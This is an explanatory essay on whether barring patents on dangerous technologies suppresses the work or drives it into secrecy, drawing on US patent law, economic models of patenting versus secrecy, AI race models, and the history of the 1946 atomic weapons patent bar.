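# Whether Denying Patents Suppresses a Dangerous Technology or Drives It into Secrecy

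## What a patent gives, what it makes public, and what changes when it is denied

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor publishes a description of how the invention works. Governments generally offer patents for any invention that is new, useful and not obvious, but some refuse them for technologies they consider dangerous. The clearest case is the United States, which has refused patents on atomic weapon inventions since 1946.

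Denying patents on a dangerous technology might lead inventors to do less work on it, or only to publish less of that work. The difference matters for nuclear weapons and for hazardous AI research, much of which companies already keep secret.

### The patent bargain

Under *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, a section of the U.S. Code of federal statutes, a patent holder may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention in the United States. This right normally ends 20 years after the filing date. An inventor can build and sell a machine without a patent, and a patent on a new explosive does not give its holder permission to make explosives. A government that denies a patent therefore withholds the power to exclude competitors, but leaves the inventor and everyone else free to build the invention.

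In exchange for that power, an applicant must describe the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person skilled in the field could make and use it. Lawyers call this duty enablement, and courts can invalidate claims that fail to meet it. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the drug company Amgen's claims to every antibody that attaches to certain spots on a cholesterol-related protein and blocks its action. Amgen had identified only 26 of these antibodies by their amino acid sequences and offered two trial-and-error methods for finding others. The justices unanimously held the claims invalid because they covered far more than Amgen had taught anyone to make.

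The U.S. patent office often publishes an application before it grants a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidential status of applications; publication of patent applications*, the office keeps a new application confidential at first and ordinarily publishes it 18 months after the earliest filing date. Scholars dispute how much engineers learn from these documents, but governments grant patents in exchange for disclosure on the assumption that engineers learn something.

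### The alternative: trade secrets

An inventor who cannot get a patent, or does not want one, can try to keep the invention secret. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Federal trade secret law, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), protects it against theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of confidence. The law expressly allows others to work backward from a product to the method behind it, or to reach the same result on their own. A patent would bind even a rival who made the discovery independently.

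Unlike a patent, secrecy has no 20-year limit and protects an invention immediately instead of after an examination. It is less clear which costs less. *Secrecy is Dead* (Bambauer 2016) cites surveys from 2013 that put the cost of obtaining a moderately complex patent at roughly $10,000. The owner of a secret avoids that expense but has to pay for confidentiality agreements and physical safeguards, and for a lawsuit if those fail. The owner must then prove in court that the secret deserved protection, whereas courts presume that a patent is valid. Secrecy is close to worthless for a self-disclosing invention, one that others can work out by examining the product sold.

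The Supreme Court case *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) shows how quickly a secret can reach a competitor. Harshaw Chemical spent 17 years and more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for radiation detectors. Some of its employees left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which opened in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by the following April. Harshaw's parent company sued and won, but only because the former employees had broken a confidence.

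The justices disagreed about how often inventors choose secrecy when a patent is available. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, and thought it "remote indeed" that an inventor confident of getting a patent would rely on secrecy instead. Justice Marshall wrote that trade secret protection, which has no time limit, can be better than a patent for someone who means to use an invention rather than license it. Harshaw may have been an example. Refusing patents changes the position only of inventors who would have sought them, so it has less effect in a field where Marshall's description fits, because much of the work there was already secret.

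### Patent bars, secrecy orders and classification

People often confuse three measures that governments apply to dangerous inventions. A patent bar forbids the patent office to grant patents on a whole class of inventions, however new or useful. The class need not be dangerous. In 2011 Congress barred patents on strategies for reducing tax, and Bambauer notes that firms keep such techniques secret. A secrecy order suspends a single patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Under classification, the government controls who may receive information and penalizes disclosure.

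If an engineer at a small paint company invents a coating that makes a drone almost invisible to radar, the measure her government uses determines what she is allowed to do next.

| | Patent bar on radar-hiding coatings | Secrecy order on her application | Classification of the coating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she get a patent? | No, as long as the rule stands | Not until the order ends | Not until the government declassifies the data |
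| Can she continue the research? | Yes | Yes, but she needs permission to tell anyone new about it | Yes, with people cleared to receive the data |
| Can she publish the recipe? | Yes | No | No |
| What about a rival who finds the same coating alone? | May use and publish it | May use and publish it, unless the rival also applies for a patent | Usually free to use and publish it, but not if the data are nuclear |

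A bar on patents alone does not forbid the research or its publication. The engineer could describe her coating at a conference the next day. She could even file an application that had no chance of being granted, and the patent office might well publish it at 18 months, before an examiner rejected it.

A secrecy order is far more intrusive. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent commissioner must issue one when a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed year after year. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the application and any claim against the government, while one who complies can seek compensation. According to the USPTO manual's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), the order covers the invention itself and bars disclosure in any form,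 even to the inventor's own employees if they did not already know of it. Milder versions allow applications in certain allied countries or let cleared people share the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024.

But the government can impose a secrecy order only if someone files a patent application. A bar on patents that removes a company's reason to file can therefore also remove the government's chance to notice the invention.

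Ordinary classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would cover the coating only if the engineer had developed it under, say, a defence contract. The exception is Restricted Data, a US legal category of nuclear information that the law treats as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. It covers the design of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel to generate energy. These measures can overlap, and the USPTO warns inventors that any duties under the classification rules or the Atomic Energy Act remain after a secrecy order expires.

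None of these measures outlaws the research, so a government that wants to stop the research has to prohibit it or require a licence.

### The American nuclear rule

The nuclear bar, section 2181 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, rules out a patent for any invention "useful solely" in using atomic energy or special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) in an atomic weapon. An invention that also has other uses can receive a patent, but the patent gives its holder no rights over its use in atomic weapons.

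The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (CCPA), which then heard appeals from the patent office, had to decide in *In re Brueckner* (1980) how strictly to read the word "solely". The inventor had applied for a patent on a fuel pellet for laser-driven nuclear fusion, and the patent office refused because such pellets were used principally in weapons development. The court reversed because the pellet also had uses outside weapons, so the full bar did not apply. The Department of Energy, which had strong reason to protect weapons secrets, argued for the same reading. An invention that is mostly military can therefore still receive a patent for its civilian uses.

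The section of the U.S. Code that bars these patents also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. Congress also provided compensation for the patents it revoked. Because the reporting duty and the Restricted Data rules operate alongside the bar, it is hard to tell from the nuclear record what denying patents did by itself.

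### Four possible results of a bar

If a company cannot patent a technology, it may drop the project because it no longer expects to recover its costs once rivals are free to copy the result. Denying the patent then suppresses the technology, in the sense that less of the dangerous work is done. Research staffs and budgets would shrink first, and fewer products would appear some years later. But the denial may only delay the technology. In *Kewanee*, the majority drew on historical studies of simultaneous discovery to argue that if one person does not discover something, someone else probably will, and fairly soon.

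Concealment means the work continues but less of it becomes public. Patents and papers decline while payrolls and laboratory spending hold steady. Firms may sign more confidentiality agreements and bring more trade secret lawsuits. Sometimes proof comes decades later, when a government opens its files or a former employee talks.

Inventors may also move to another field or another country, which is called displacement. The barred field shrinks, and inventors who used to work in it appear elsewhere. Whether the public is safer depends on where they went. The danger falls if a chemist gives up nerve agents to work on paint, but not if the chemist continues the same project abroad.

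The remaining possibility is that researchers publish openly without a patent. University scientists build careers on papers more than on patents, so a bar on patents may have little effect on them. Patents would disappear while papers and conference talks continued as before. For a dangerous technology this could be the worst result, because the method would be public and nobody would have a legal right to stop others from using it.

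These results can occur together, even inside one company that publishes its theory and hides its manufacturing method. In a hypothetical field of 100 inventors, a bar on patents might lead 20 to give up, 50 to carry on in secret, 20 to go abroad and 10 to publish freely. New patents in the field would fall to zero, as they would if all 100 had given up. The patent count is therefore almost useless for determining whether the bar suppressed the work or drove it into secrecy, although it is the easiest figure to collect.

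### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Counting researchers or spending is better, but simply comparing the years before and after a bar on patents can still be very misleading. Fields grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to patents, such as a war ending, a budget changing, or a cheaper instrument attracting newcomers.

Economists often deal with this through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Here is an invented case that counts researchers in two fields:

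| | Before the bar | After the bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field that loses patents | 200 | 220 | +20 |
| Similar field that keeps them | 200 | 260 | +60 |

The barred field's growth of 20 researchers, shown in the first row, doesn't establish that the bar failed to discourage research, because the similar field grew by 60. If the barred field would also have grown by 60 without the bar, the estimated effect of the bar is 20 − 60 = −40 researchers.

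The comparison depends on the assumption that the two fields would have continued to move together if patents had not been denied. Analysts usually check whether they did so for several years beforehand, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. The method is hard to apply to dangerous technologies because a government that bars patents in a field may start funding research there at the same time. The interpretation also depends on what is counted. If the table had counted published papers, a figure of −40 would be as consistent with concealment as with suppression.

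Displacement can also distort the comparison. Suppose both fields would have grown to 240 researchers without the bar, but the bar caused 20 to move from the barred field to the other. The totals would then be 220 and 260, the same as in the table. The calculation would still give −40, although the barred field lost only 20 researchers and nobody stopped doing research.

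## What economic models predict an inventor will do without a patent

### The inventor's choice

An inventor deciding whether to start a project can compare the cost of the research (C), the value of the invention with a patent (P) and its value as a trade secret (S). P and S are expected values, since the research may fail, a court may strike down the patent and the secret may leak. The inventor goes ahead if P or S exceeds C, and chooses whichever form of protection is worth more. A patent bar removes P, so the inventor then goes ahead only if S exceeds C.

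| Order of the amounts | With patents available | Under a bar | Effect of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S exceeds both P and C | Inventor keeps the invention secret | Inventor keeps the invention secret | None |
| P exceeds S, and S exceeds C | Inventor patents | Inventor continues in secret | Concealment |
| P exceeds C, and C exceeds S | Inventor patents | Inventor drops the project | Suppression |

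Suppose the research costs $10 million and the invention would be worth $30 million with a patent. If it would be worth $18 million as a secret, a bar on patenting costs the inventor $12 million, but the project is still profitable and continues in secret. If it would be worth only $6 million as a secret, the inventor drops it. The bar leaves the inventor worse off either way and would probably draw complaints in both cases, so industry protests are poor evidence that a bar suppresses research.

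The comparison leaves out displacement and open publication by academics.

### A field of 100 projects

In a hypothetical field of 100 projects, companies keep 60 secret and patent the other 40. If patents were barred, inventors would keep 25 of those 40 secret and drop the other 15. Total activity would fall by 15%, while the number of published projects would fall from 40 to zero.

Whether the public is safer depends on what publication does. Suppose each project carries one unit of expected harm. Publishing it adds harm m, because the technique reaches people who might misuse it, and removes harm b, because others can use the information to build defences. Total harm before the bar is 100 + 40(m − b). Afterwards it is 85, since 85 projects remain and nobody publishes any of them. The change is therefore

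−15 + 40(b − m).

The bar increases total harm only if b − m exceeds 15/40, or 0.375. Total harm rises by 5 units if b is 0.6 and m is 0.1, but falls by 7 if b is 0.5 and m is 0.3. If publication does more to spread the danger than to help defenders, the bar reduces harm both by stopping some projects and by keeping others secret.

The threshold is the share of formerly patented projects that inventors drop, so the 60 projects that were always secret don't affect it. If inventors dropped 35 of the 40 formerly patented projects and hid the other 5, b − m would have to exceed 0.875 for the patent bar to do net damage.

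*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a similar trade-off for an AI laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders fix the weakness, but a rival may take it as a sign of the laboratory's progress and speed up. If the laboratory's only reward for speaking is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt both firms, it warns only when the defensive benefit outweighs the risk from the faster rival. If it also receives an outside reward for reporting, it may warn even when the benefit does not outweigh that risk. A patent is also an outside reward, so a company's decision to publish in exchange for exclusive rights does not show that it thinks the benefit to defenders exceeds the harm from disclosure. That harm is probably greater for a patent than for a warning in Ding's model, because the warning contains no technical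 instructions.

### Inventions that give themselves away

The split between concealed and suppressed projects depends heavily on how easily outsiders can see how an invention works. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg coined the term "self-disclosing" for inventions whose workings are easy to see. *What Does the Public Get* (Strandburg, 2004) distinguishes these from "non-self-disclosing" inventions when analysing what the public receives in exchange for a patent.

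Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, turn this distinction into a formula. They give each invention a visibility φ between 0 and 1. A patent is worth more when visibility is high, because a patent holder who can't see rivals using an invention can't sue them. A secret is worth less when visibility is high, because it is harder to keep. If v is the value of having the invention to oneself, then

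value with a patent = φ(1 + λ)v

value as a secret = τ(1 − φ)v

where λ stands for side benefits of a patent, such as reputation, and τ for the strength of trade secret law. The inventor patents when φ is at least τ/(1 + λ + τ). Commercial value drops out of that condition, but it still determines whether the project can cover its costs.

Combining these formulas with the cost of research shows when a bar on patents would have an effect. The hypothetical cases below assume that v is $100 million, τ is 0.8, λ is zero and each project costs $30 million.

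| Invention | Visibility | Value with a patent | Value as a secret | Effect of a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat treatment used only inside a factory | 0.2 | $20 million | $64 million | None |
| Coating that a rival could analyse with some effort | 0.5 | $50 million | $40 million | Concealment |
| Hinge that any buyer can take apart | 0.9 | $90 million | $8 million | Suppression |

A bar on patents would thus suppress mainly the inventions that are hardest to hide. The public would lose little information from not having a patent on the hinge, since anyone who bought one could learn how it worked. Patent documents matter most for inventions like the coating, which inventors would keep secret.

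Ganglmair and Reimers tested part of this using the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that 47 American states adopted in different years from 1981 onwards and that usually strengthened the protection of secrets. They assumed that processes are on average less visible than products, in which case stronger secrecy law should draw inventors of processes away from patents more than inventors of products. In a difference-in-differences comparison of almost 1.5 million patents, they found that a state's adoption of the act reduced the probability that a patent covered a process by about 2.2%, roughly from 42.3% to 41.4%. The effect was largest among individual inventors. The direction of the effect fits the model, but the effect is small, and modestly strengthening secrecy law is a much smaller change than removing all patents in a field.

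Ganglmair and Reimers also estimated the effects on the wider economy. Stronger secrecy law encouraged research, but it could leave society worse off where research was already fairly profitable, because less disclosure meant less follow-on invention (later inventions that build on earlier ones). They count this reduction as a loss, but with a weapon technology it might be the main benefit of a bar. In the 100-project example, it would reduce harm by avoiding m.

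Some inventors need neither patents nor secrecy. In *Users as Innovators* (2008), Strandburg considers people and firms who invent for their own use, from manufacturers improving a production line to hobbyists who enjoy the work. Many of them gain enough from using the invention to justify the effort, and they often benefit from sharing it freely. Denying them patents would not change their decision to invent. A government that develops a weapon for its own arsenal is in a similar position because it does not expect to recover the cost from customers.

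### Why the largest inventions may already be secret

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) examines whether the size of an invention affects the inventor's choice between patenting and secrecy. It models two competing manufacturers, one of which has found a cheaper process. Only the inventor knows how much cheaper it is. The inventor decides whether to patent and how much of the know-how to disclose. The rival then either stays with the old process or copies what the inventor disclosed, risking damages if there is a patent. Finally, both firms decide how much to produce.

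Disclosure helps the rival copy the invention, but it also proves that the inventor has low costs. A rival that believes this will expect strong competition and produce less. Anton and Yao measure the strength of the patent by g, the chance that a court finds infringement multiplied by the royalty it would impose. A 50% chance of a 20% royalty gives a g of 0.1.

For a small improvement, the inventor patents and discloses everything, because the cost saving is too small for the rival to risk a lawsuit by copying it. For a medium-sized improvement, the inventor patents but keeps some know-how secret. The rival copies what is disclosed, and the expected damages work like a licence fee. For a large improvement, the inventor may choose not to patent and rely mainly on secrecy. Most of the profit then comes from having much lower costs than the rival, so the inventor gains more by protecting that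 advantage than by collecting damages.

This last result holds only when patents are weak (g below one third) and the old process is expensive enough relative to demand. As g approaches 1, inventors patent and fully disclose inventions of every size.

A bar on patents reduces g to zero. In a field where patents were already weak, it would lead firms to conceal mostly small and medium improvements, because they were already hiding the large ones. If large advances are also the most dangerous, the 60 secret projects in the earlier example carry most of the harm, and the bar would not affect them. In a field with strong patents, a bar would remove protection from large inventions as well.

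The model begins after the research has finished, so it can predict concealment but not suppression. It also assumes that the rival does no research. Anton and Yao argue that full patenting would not return if the rival could invent too, but they leave the complete analysis to later work. They also treat g as fixed, however much the inventor discloses. *In the Interest of Full Disclosure* examines a similar contest in which fuller disclosure improves the inventor's chance of winning a lawsuit. Higher damages then lead all inventors to disclose more, while better odds of winning lead them to disclose more about small inventions and less about large ones. Weakening patents can therefore affect disclosure differently depending on whether a court or legislature reduces damages or the inventor's odds of winning.

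The evidence on the size of inventions also tends to go against Anton and Yao. Ganglmair and Reimers note that theorists disagree about whether inventors are more likely to patent their more valuable inventions, but that most empirical studies find they are.

### How a bar makes secrecy safer

A company that keeps an invention secret also risks someone else making the same invention and patenting it. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka, in *Simultaneous Model of Innovation, Secrecy, and Patent Policy* (2006), give the example of the telephone. Two hours after Alexander Graham Bell filed his application, the patent office received another for the same invention. Where competitors are likely to make the same invention at about the same time, a firm that does not patent may be letting one of them do so.

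The same economists set out the incentives in *Secrecy versus patenting* (2007) with a simple example of two firms. Suppose each has an even chance of making the invention. A firm that has it alone earns $100 million, and two firms that share the market earn $40 million each. A secret stays secret with a probability of 80%, while a patent succeeds in excluding the rival with a probability of only 60%. If the protection fails, competition wipes out the profit. If both firms apply for a patent, each has an equal chance of getting it. Putting these invented numbers into their formulas gives a firm's expected profit before research costs:

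| | Rival would choose secrecy | Rival would choose a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses secrecy | $28 million | $20 million |
| Firm chooses a patent | $30 million | $22.5 million |

Each firm does better by patenting, whatever its rival does, even though a patent protects less well than secrecy. Both firms therefore patent, and each expects $22.5 million. If neither could patent, each would expect $28 million.

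A bar that applies to everyone thus raises the value of secrecy, in this case from $20 million to $28 million. The higher figure is the S to use when predicting the effect of a bar. If the research costs $21 million, a firm would lose money by keeping its work secret while its rival could still get a patent, but it would profit from secrecy under a general bar. The bar would even make a $25 million project worthwhile, though neither firm would start it while patents were available.

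In the field of 100 projects, this could prevent some of the 15 expected closures. If 10 of those projects continued in secret, activity would fall by only 5%, and the patent bar would do more harm than good once b − m exceeded 5/40, or 0.125.

The gain in profit depends on the two firms being able to share the market profitably. In the full 2007 model, which has many inventors, any two with the same invention compete their profits down to zero, so a bar on patents never increases research spending. Where patents are strong enough that every firm uses them, a bar generally reduces spending. Where patents are weaker, so that some firms patent while others keep identical inventions secret, a bar leaves spending unchanged and only makes the patenting firms turn to secrecy too. Secrecy may also offer so little protection that nobody would invest without a patent. Kultti and colleagues give the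 example of new drugs, which secrecy barely protects because a company has to reveal so much to bring one to market.

How much a bar on patents makes secrecy safer depends largely on what the law allows an independent inventor to do. Some countries have prior-user rights, which let a firm keep using its own invention after someone else patents it. Firms there already have less to fear from a rival's patent, so a bar does less to make secrecy safer. A bar in one country also leaves a company exposed to rivals' patents in its export markets.

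An inventor may also publish to stop a rival from patenting the same invention, since an invention that is already public is no longer new. IBM and Xerox both ran journals in which they disclosed inventions without patenting them. A bar on patents removes this reason to publish, because rivals cannot patent the invention either.

The effect of a patent bar on informal conversation is harder to predict. Dasaratha (2020), in *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation*, models firms that need to combine several ideas to make a product. Each firm chooses how openly to deal with the others, and openness brings in ideas but also lets the firm's own ideas out. Patents reduce the incentive to be secretive, which suggests that engineers would talk less under a bar. But Dasaratha finds that patent holders can be less attractive partners, and that patents can prevent any productive exchange. Academics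 and other researchers with no reason for secrecy can carry ideas between firms, and a bar on patents would not stop them.

### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

Competitors also learn from publication how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race to build powerful AI more dangerous, even if nobody learns a new technique.

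In the model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chances. But the winner's project succeeds only with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

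Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a race between two teams:

| What teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions just far enough that the other team would gain nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. The smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it keeps, and it keeps almost none if the two are nearly level. When teams know only their own capability, the less capable ones take the most risk, so the danger is greatest when the winner has low capability. Such a winner becomes unlikely as μ rises.

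If a bar on patents stopped teams from learning about each other, it would move them from the bottom row towards the middle one. That reduces the risk from 42% to 33% in the first case but raises it from 67% to 78% in the second. Teams would still know more than those in the top row, because each could measure its own progress. The bar would have less effect if companies continued to reveal their progress through products and announcements.

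Patents also differ from the information in this model because they teach methods. If a published method helps the team in second place catch up, the leader loses some of its margin and cuts safety further, which strengthens the case for barring patents. But Armstrong and colleagues give teams no way to learn safety techniques from each other, so the model leaves out one of the main benefits of publication.

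They also treat enmity as fixed. A patent can make coming second worse, because the winner may stop the loser from using the invention. Denying patents would remove that power and might make the race less desperate. The effect would be slight if, as they assume, the first AI is so powerful that its owner hardly needs legal protection.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that knowing about rivals encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced over at least five rounds. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe moves, and people can react to falling behind only if they know about it. However, the risk in this game fell only on the player who took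 it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model destroys the value of the race for everyone.

The most doubtful assumption is that each team chooses its safety level only once. As *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, this leaves no room for firms to watch each other and coordinate over time. In that paper's own model, firms can stop, and when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they cannot monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition.

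*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance and can pause. When the danger is low, both can race indefinitely, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown that starts when they are level at the edge of what is safe. Greater danger rules out perpetual racing. According to the summary of this work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A patent bar that hid each firm's progress could therefore make a one-off race safer but still undermine an agreement to slow down.

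## Whether the patent bar slowed nuclear weapons work

American nuclear weapons scientists rarely had the choice between patenting and secrecy that economic models usually assume inventors have. They were working in secret years before Congress barred patents on nuclear weapons in 1946, and the government paid for nearly all of their research.

### Secrecy came before the bar

Physicists introduced the secrecy themselves. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of US controls on nuclear information, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began urging colleagues in February 1939 to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. A French team published anyway. In April 1940 a US admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit, since the government would do nothing. That June a committee under the physicist Gregory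 Breit began reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and journals would eventually print them with their original dates so the physicists kept credit for their discoveries.

One of the papers that scientists withheld reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The German programme might have gone differently if they had seen the American result. Concealment can therefore slow a rival even when it doesn't reduce the work at home. But it can also reveal that there is a secret. A Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

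### How the Manhattan Project used patents

In March 1942, Vannevar Bush, the head of the US government's wartime research office, was worried about two patent applications that French physicists had filed for a nuclear reactor. In *This Week in Nuclear History* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that granting them would have published the idea and given foreigners a claim on American reactors, but contesting them might have meant discussing atomic energy in open court. The patent commissioner pointed out that a law from the First World War let him keep such applications secret and postpone any decision, and Bush had him do so.

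That summer President Roosevelt directed officials to control as much of the bomb project as possible through patents. According to the official history of the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the project, its lawyers renegotiated earlier contracts that had let companies keep their inventions. By the end of 1946 they were overseeing the patent terms of 2,424 contracts and subcontracts. They had recorded 5,600 inventions in 493 classes and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications. They had filed about 1,765 applications, roughly 1,250 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Canada. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, gives 2,100 as the number filed, but the official history lists that as the number approved.

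The government did not expect to earn royalties from these patents. Captain Robert Lavender, who ran the programme, told a Senate committee that he had filed applications on the bomb itself because he expected many outsiders to apply once it "went off". The first to file has an advantage when two people claim the same invention. Officials also feared that scientists might use patents to influence the project. They therefore wanted the government to own the patents, and they kept the contents secret. In 1945 the government released most of its secret wartime applications but held back the nuclear ones.

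Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave a more ambitious reason in his 1945 public statement on the bomb, saying that controlling patents would help keep the weapon out of enemy hands. Picker (2014), a law professor, doubts that a country willing to attack the United States would respect its patents. The same objection applies to a patent bar, because a foreign government does not need an American patent to build a bomb.

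The patent programme may even have made the project less secure. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb*, a 2008 radio report, notes that the project usually divided information among its staff and disguised it with code names, whereas the patent applications explained everything in language an engineer could understand. An outsider could also have learned that a subject was sensitive by applying for a patent and receiving a secrecy notice, though apparently no spy tried this.

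Wellerstein said on the programme that, as far as he could tell, the patents had almost no effect on history. In the journal article *Patenting the bomb* (2008), he calls the government's patent effort an ad hoc attempt at legal control that now seems inadequate, if not unnecessary. He is judging the government's decision to collect patents, not Congress's later decision to bar them. Still, if owning nearly all the wartime patents made so little difference, it is hard to see how abolishing the remaining private ones could have made much.

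### What Congress added in 1946

The secrecy law that Bush had used was a wartime measure. Newman and Miller wrote soon after the war, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, that it presumably did not cover applications filed in peacetime. An ordinary patent would have made a weapon design public, and Congress could not sensibly create permanently secret patents, because lawsuits over them would have been very confusing. A bar avoided both problems by taking these inventions out of the patent system.

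The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons or in producing their fuel. It also directed the new Atomic Energy Commission to fund private research, including research for military purposes, and allowed it to pay awards to inventors who could not obtain patents. Congress would hardly have done either if it had wanted to discourage invention. It meant the bar to conceal weapons inventions and tried to prevent it from suppressing them.

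The bar was only one of several controls in the Act:

| What a private inventor might want to do | Rule under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|
| Own plutonium or enriched uranium | Forbidden, because the Commission owned all of it |
| Own a plant able to make enough fuel for a bomb | Forbidden, because only the Commission could own one |
| Build or sell an atomic weapon | A crime without the Commission's permission |
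| Reveal a weapon design, with reason to believe this would harm the United States or help a foreign country | Up to 10 years in prison |
| Reveal a design with intent to harm the United States | Up to life in prison, or death if a jury recommended it |
| Do research on weapons | Allowed |
| Patent an invention useful only in weapons | Forbidden |

This Act also created the duty to report nuclear inventions and gave inventors 60 days to do so. The Commission could supply small amounts of nuclear material for private research, but never enough for a bomb.

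Congress narrowed the bar in 1954 to encourage civilian nuclear power but kept it for weapons. The present rule descends from the 1946 provision, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

### Whom the bar could have discouraged

The bar could have slowed weapons work by removing a profit motive only if private inventors would otherwise have entered the field. Some had already sought patents. Szilard filed a British application on nuclear chain reactions in 1934. In 1939 the French team that worried Bush prepared applications for reactors and an atomic bomb, and France granted the bomb patent in 1951. *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a February 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, described Lavender's testimony that several people, including foreigners, had applied for atomic energy patents before the United States began building the bomb.

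These people patented ideas, which cost much less than building weapons. Time magazine reported that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, estimated that continuing to make bombs would cost $500 million a year. No company would have spent that much in the hope of collecting royalties, especially with only one lawful customer. Private inventors might have contributed designs and components, but they could not have run a weapons programme.

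For the bar to slow weapons work, patents would also have had to pay inventors more than the alternatives Congress left open, and Newman and Miller argue that they would not have. Under a 1910 law, an inventor could not withhold a patented device from the government or set its price, and a court decided the royalty. Since the government was the only permitted user of atomic weapons and would compensate inventors anyway, they conclude that denying a patent took away "nothing of practical value". Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee behind the Act, so he had a reason to make the patent rules sound generous.

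His argument depends on how the Commission's awards compared with the royalties a court would have set. Suppose an engineer without a government contract could design a weapon component for $100,000 and expected $150,000 in royalties if she could patent it. Under the patent bar, she could only ask the Commission for an award. She would still go ahead if she expected an award of $120,000, but not if she expected $80,000. Keeping the design secret would not help, because she would have to report it and could not legally sell it to anyone else.

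The Commission paid some large sums, but slowly. In 1953 it gave the physicist Enrico Fermi and his former colleagues from Rome $300,000 for a patent on slowing neutrons, a process essential to reactors. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) reports that this payment came 18 years after they first applied for a patent and was far less than the sum initially agreed. The Commission's managers had used the 1946 Act to argue that it owed nothing. In 1955 the Commission awarded $100,000 to each of the chemists and physicists who had developed the main plutonium processes. Wellerstein thinks these patents would have been worth much more in a commercial market.

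These inventors had made their discoveries before or during the war. The Act guaranteed "just compensation" to people whose existing patents it revoked, but said only that the Commission "may" grant an award for a new weapon invention. Someone considering such work in 1950 therefore had reason to expect a slow and uncertain payment. Newman and Miller probably overstate their case, and the bar may have cost some inventors money.

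Most people in the field did not need a patent to recover their costs, because the government had already paid them. The chemical company du Pont insisted on having no patent rights at all in its contract to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The companies that worked on the bomb valued patents mainly for other markets, which the 1946 bar did not affect. General Electric bargained to keep the inventions that were not important to the project, and other firms received exclusive rights outside atomic energy.

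The remaining condition is that no other rule had already stopped these inventors. Other rules had plainly stopped anyone who wanted to make nuclear fuel or build a weapon. Restoring patents in 1947 would not have let such a person own plutonium, sell a bomb or publish the design. Only research was still legal without the government's permission. The bar could therefore have discouraged only the people, probably very few, who would design weapons or components without a contract, could pay for the work themselves and would do it for royalties but not for an award.

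### What the stockpile and foreign tests show

The number of American warheads rose quickly after the bar took effect. The government later declassified these figures:

| Year | US warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | |
| 1946 | 9 | Congress bars patents on weapon inventions |
| 1947 | 13 | |
| 1948 | 50 | |
| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test, 29 August |
| 1950 | 299 | |
| 1951 | 438 | |
| 1952 | 841 | First British test, 3 October |
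| 1953 | 1,169 | |
| 1954 | 1,703 | |
| 1955 | 2,422 | |

The bar clearly did not prevent a huge expansion of the arsenal, but the figures can't show whether the expansion would have been faster without it. Warhead numbers depended largely on how much plutonium and enriched uranium the government's plants produced and how much money Congress gave them, so a loss of private inventors might not have appeared in the totals. No similar weapons field kept its patents while receiving the same funding, so a difference-in-differences comparison is not possible.

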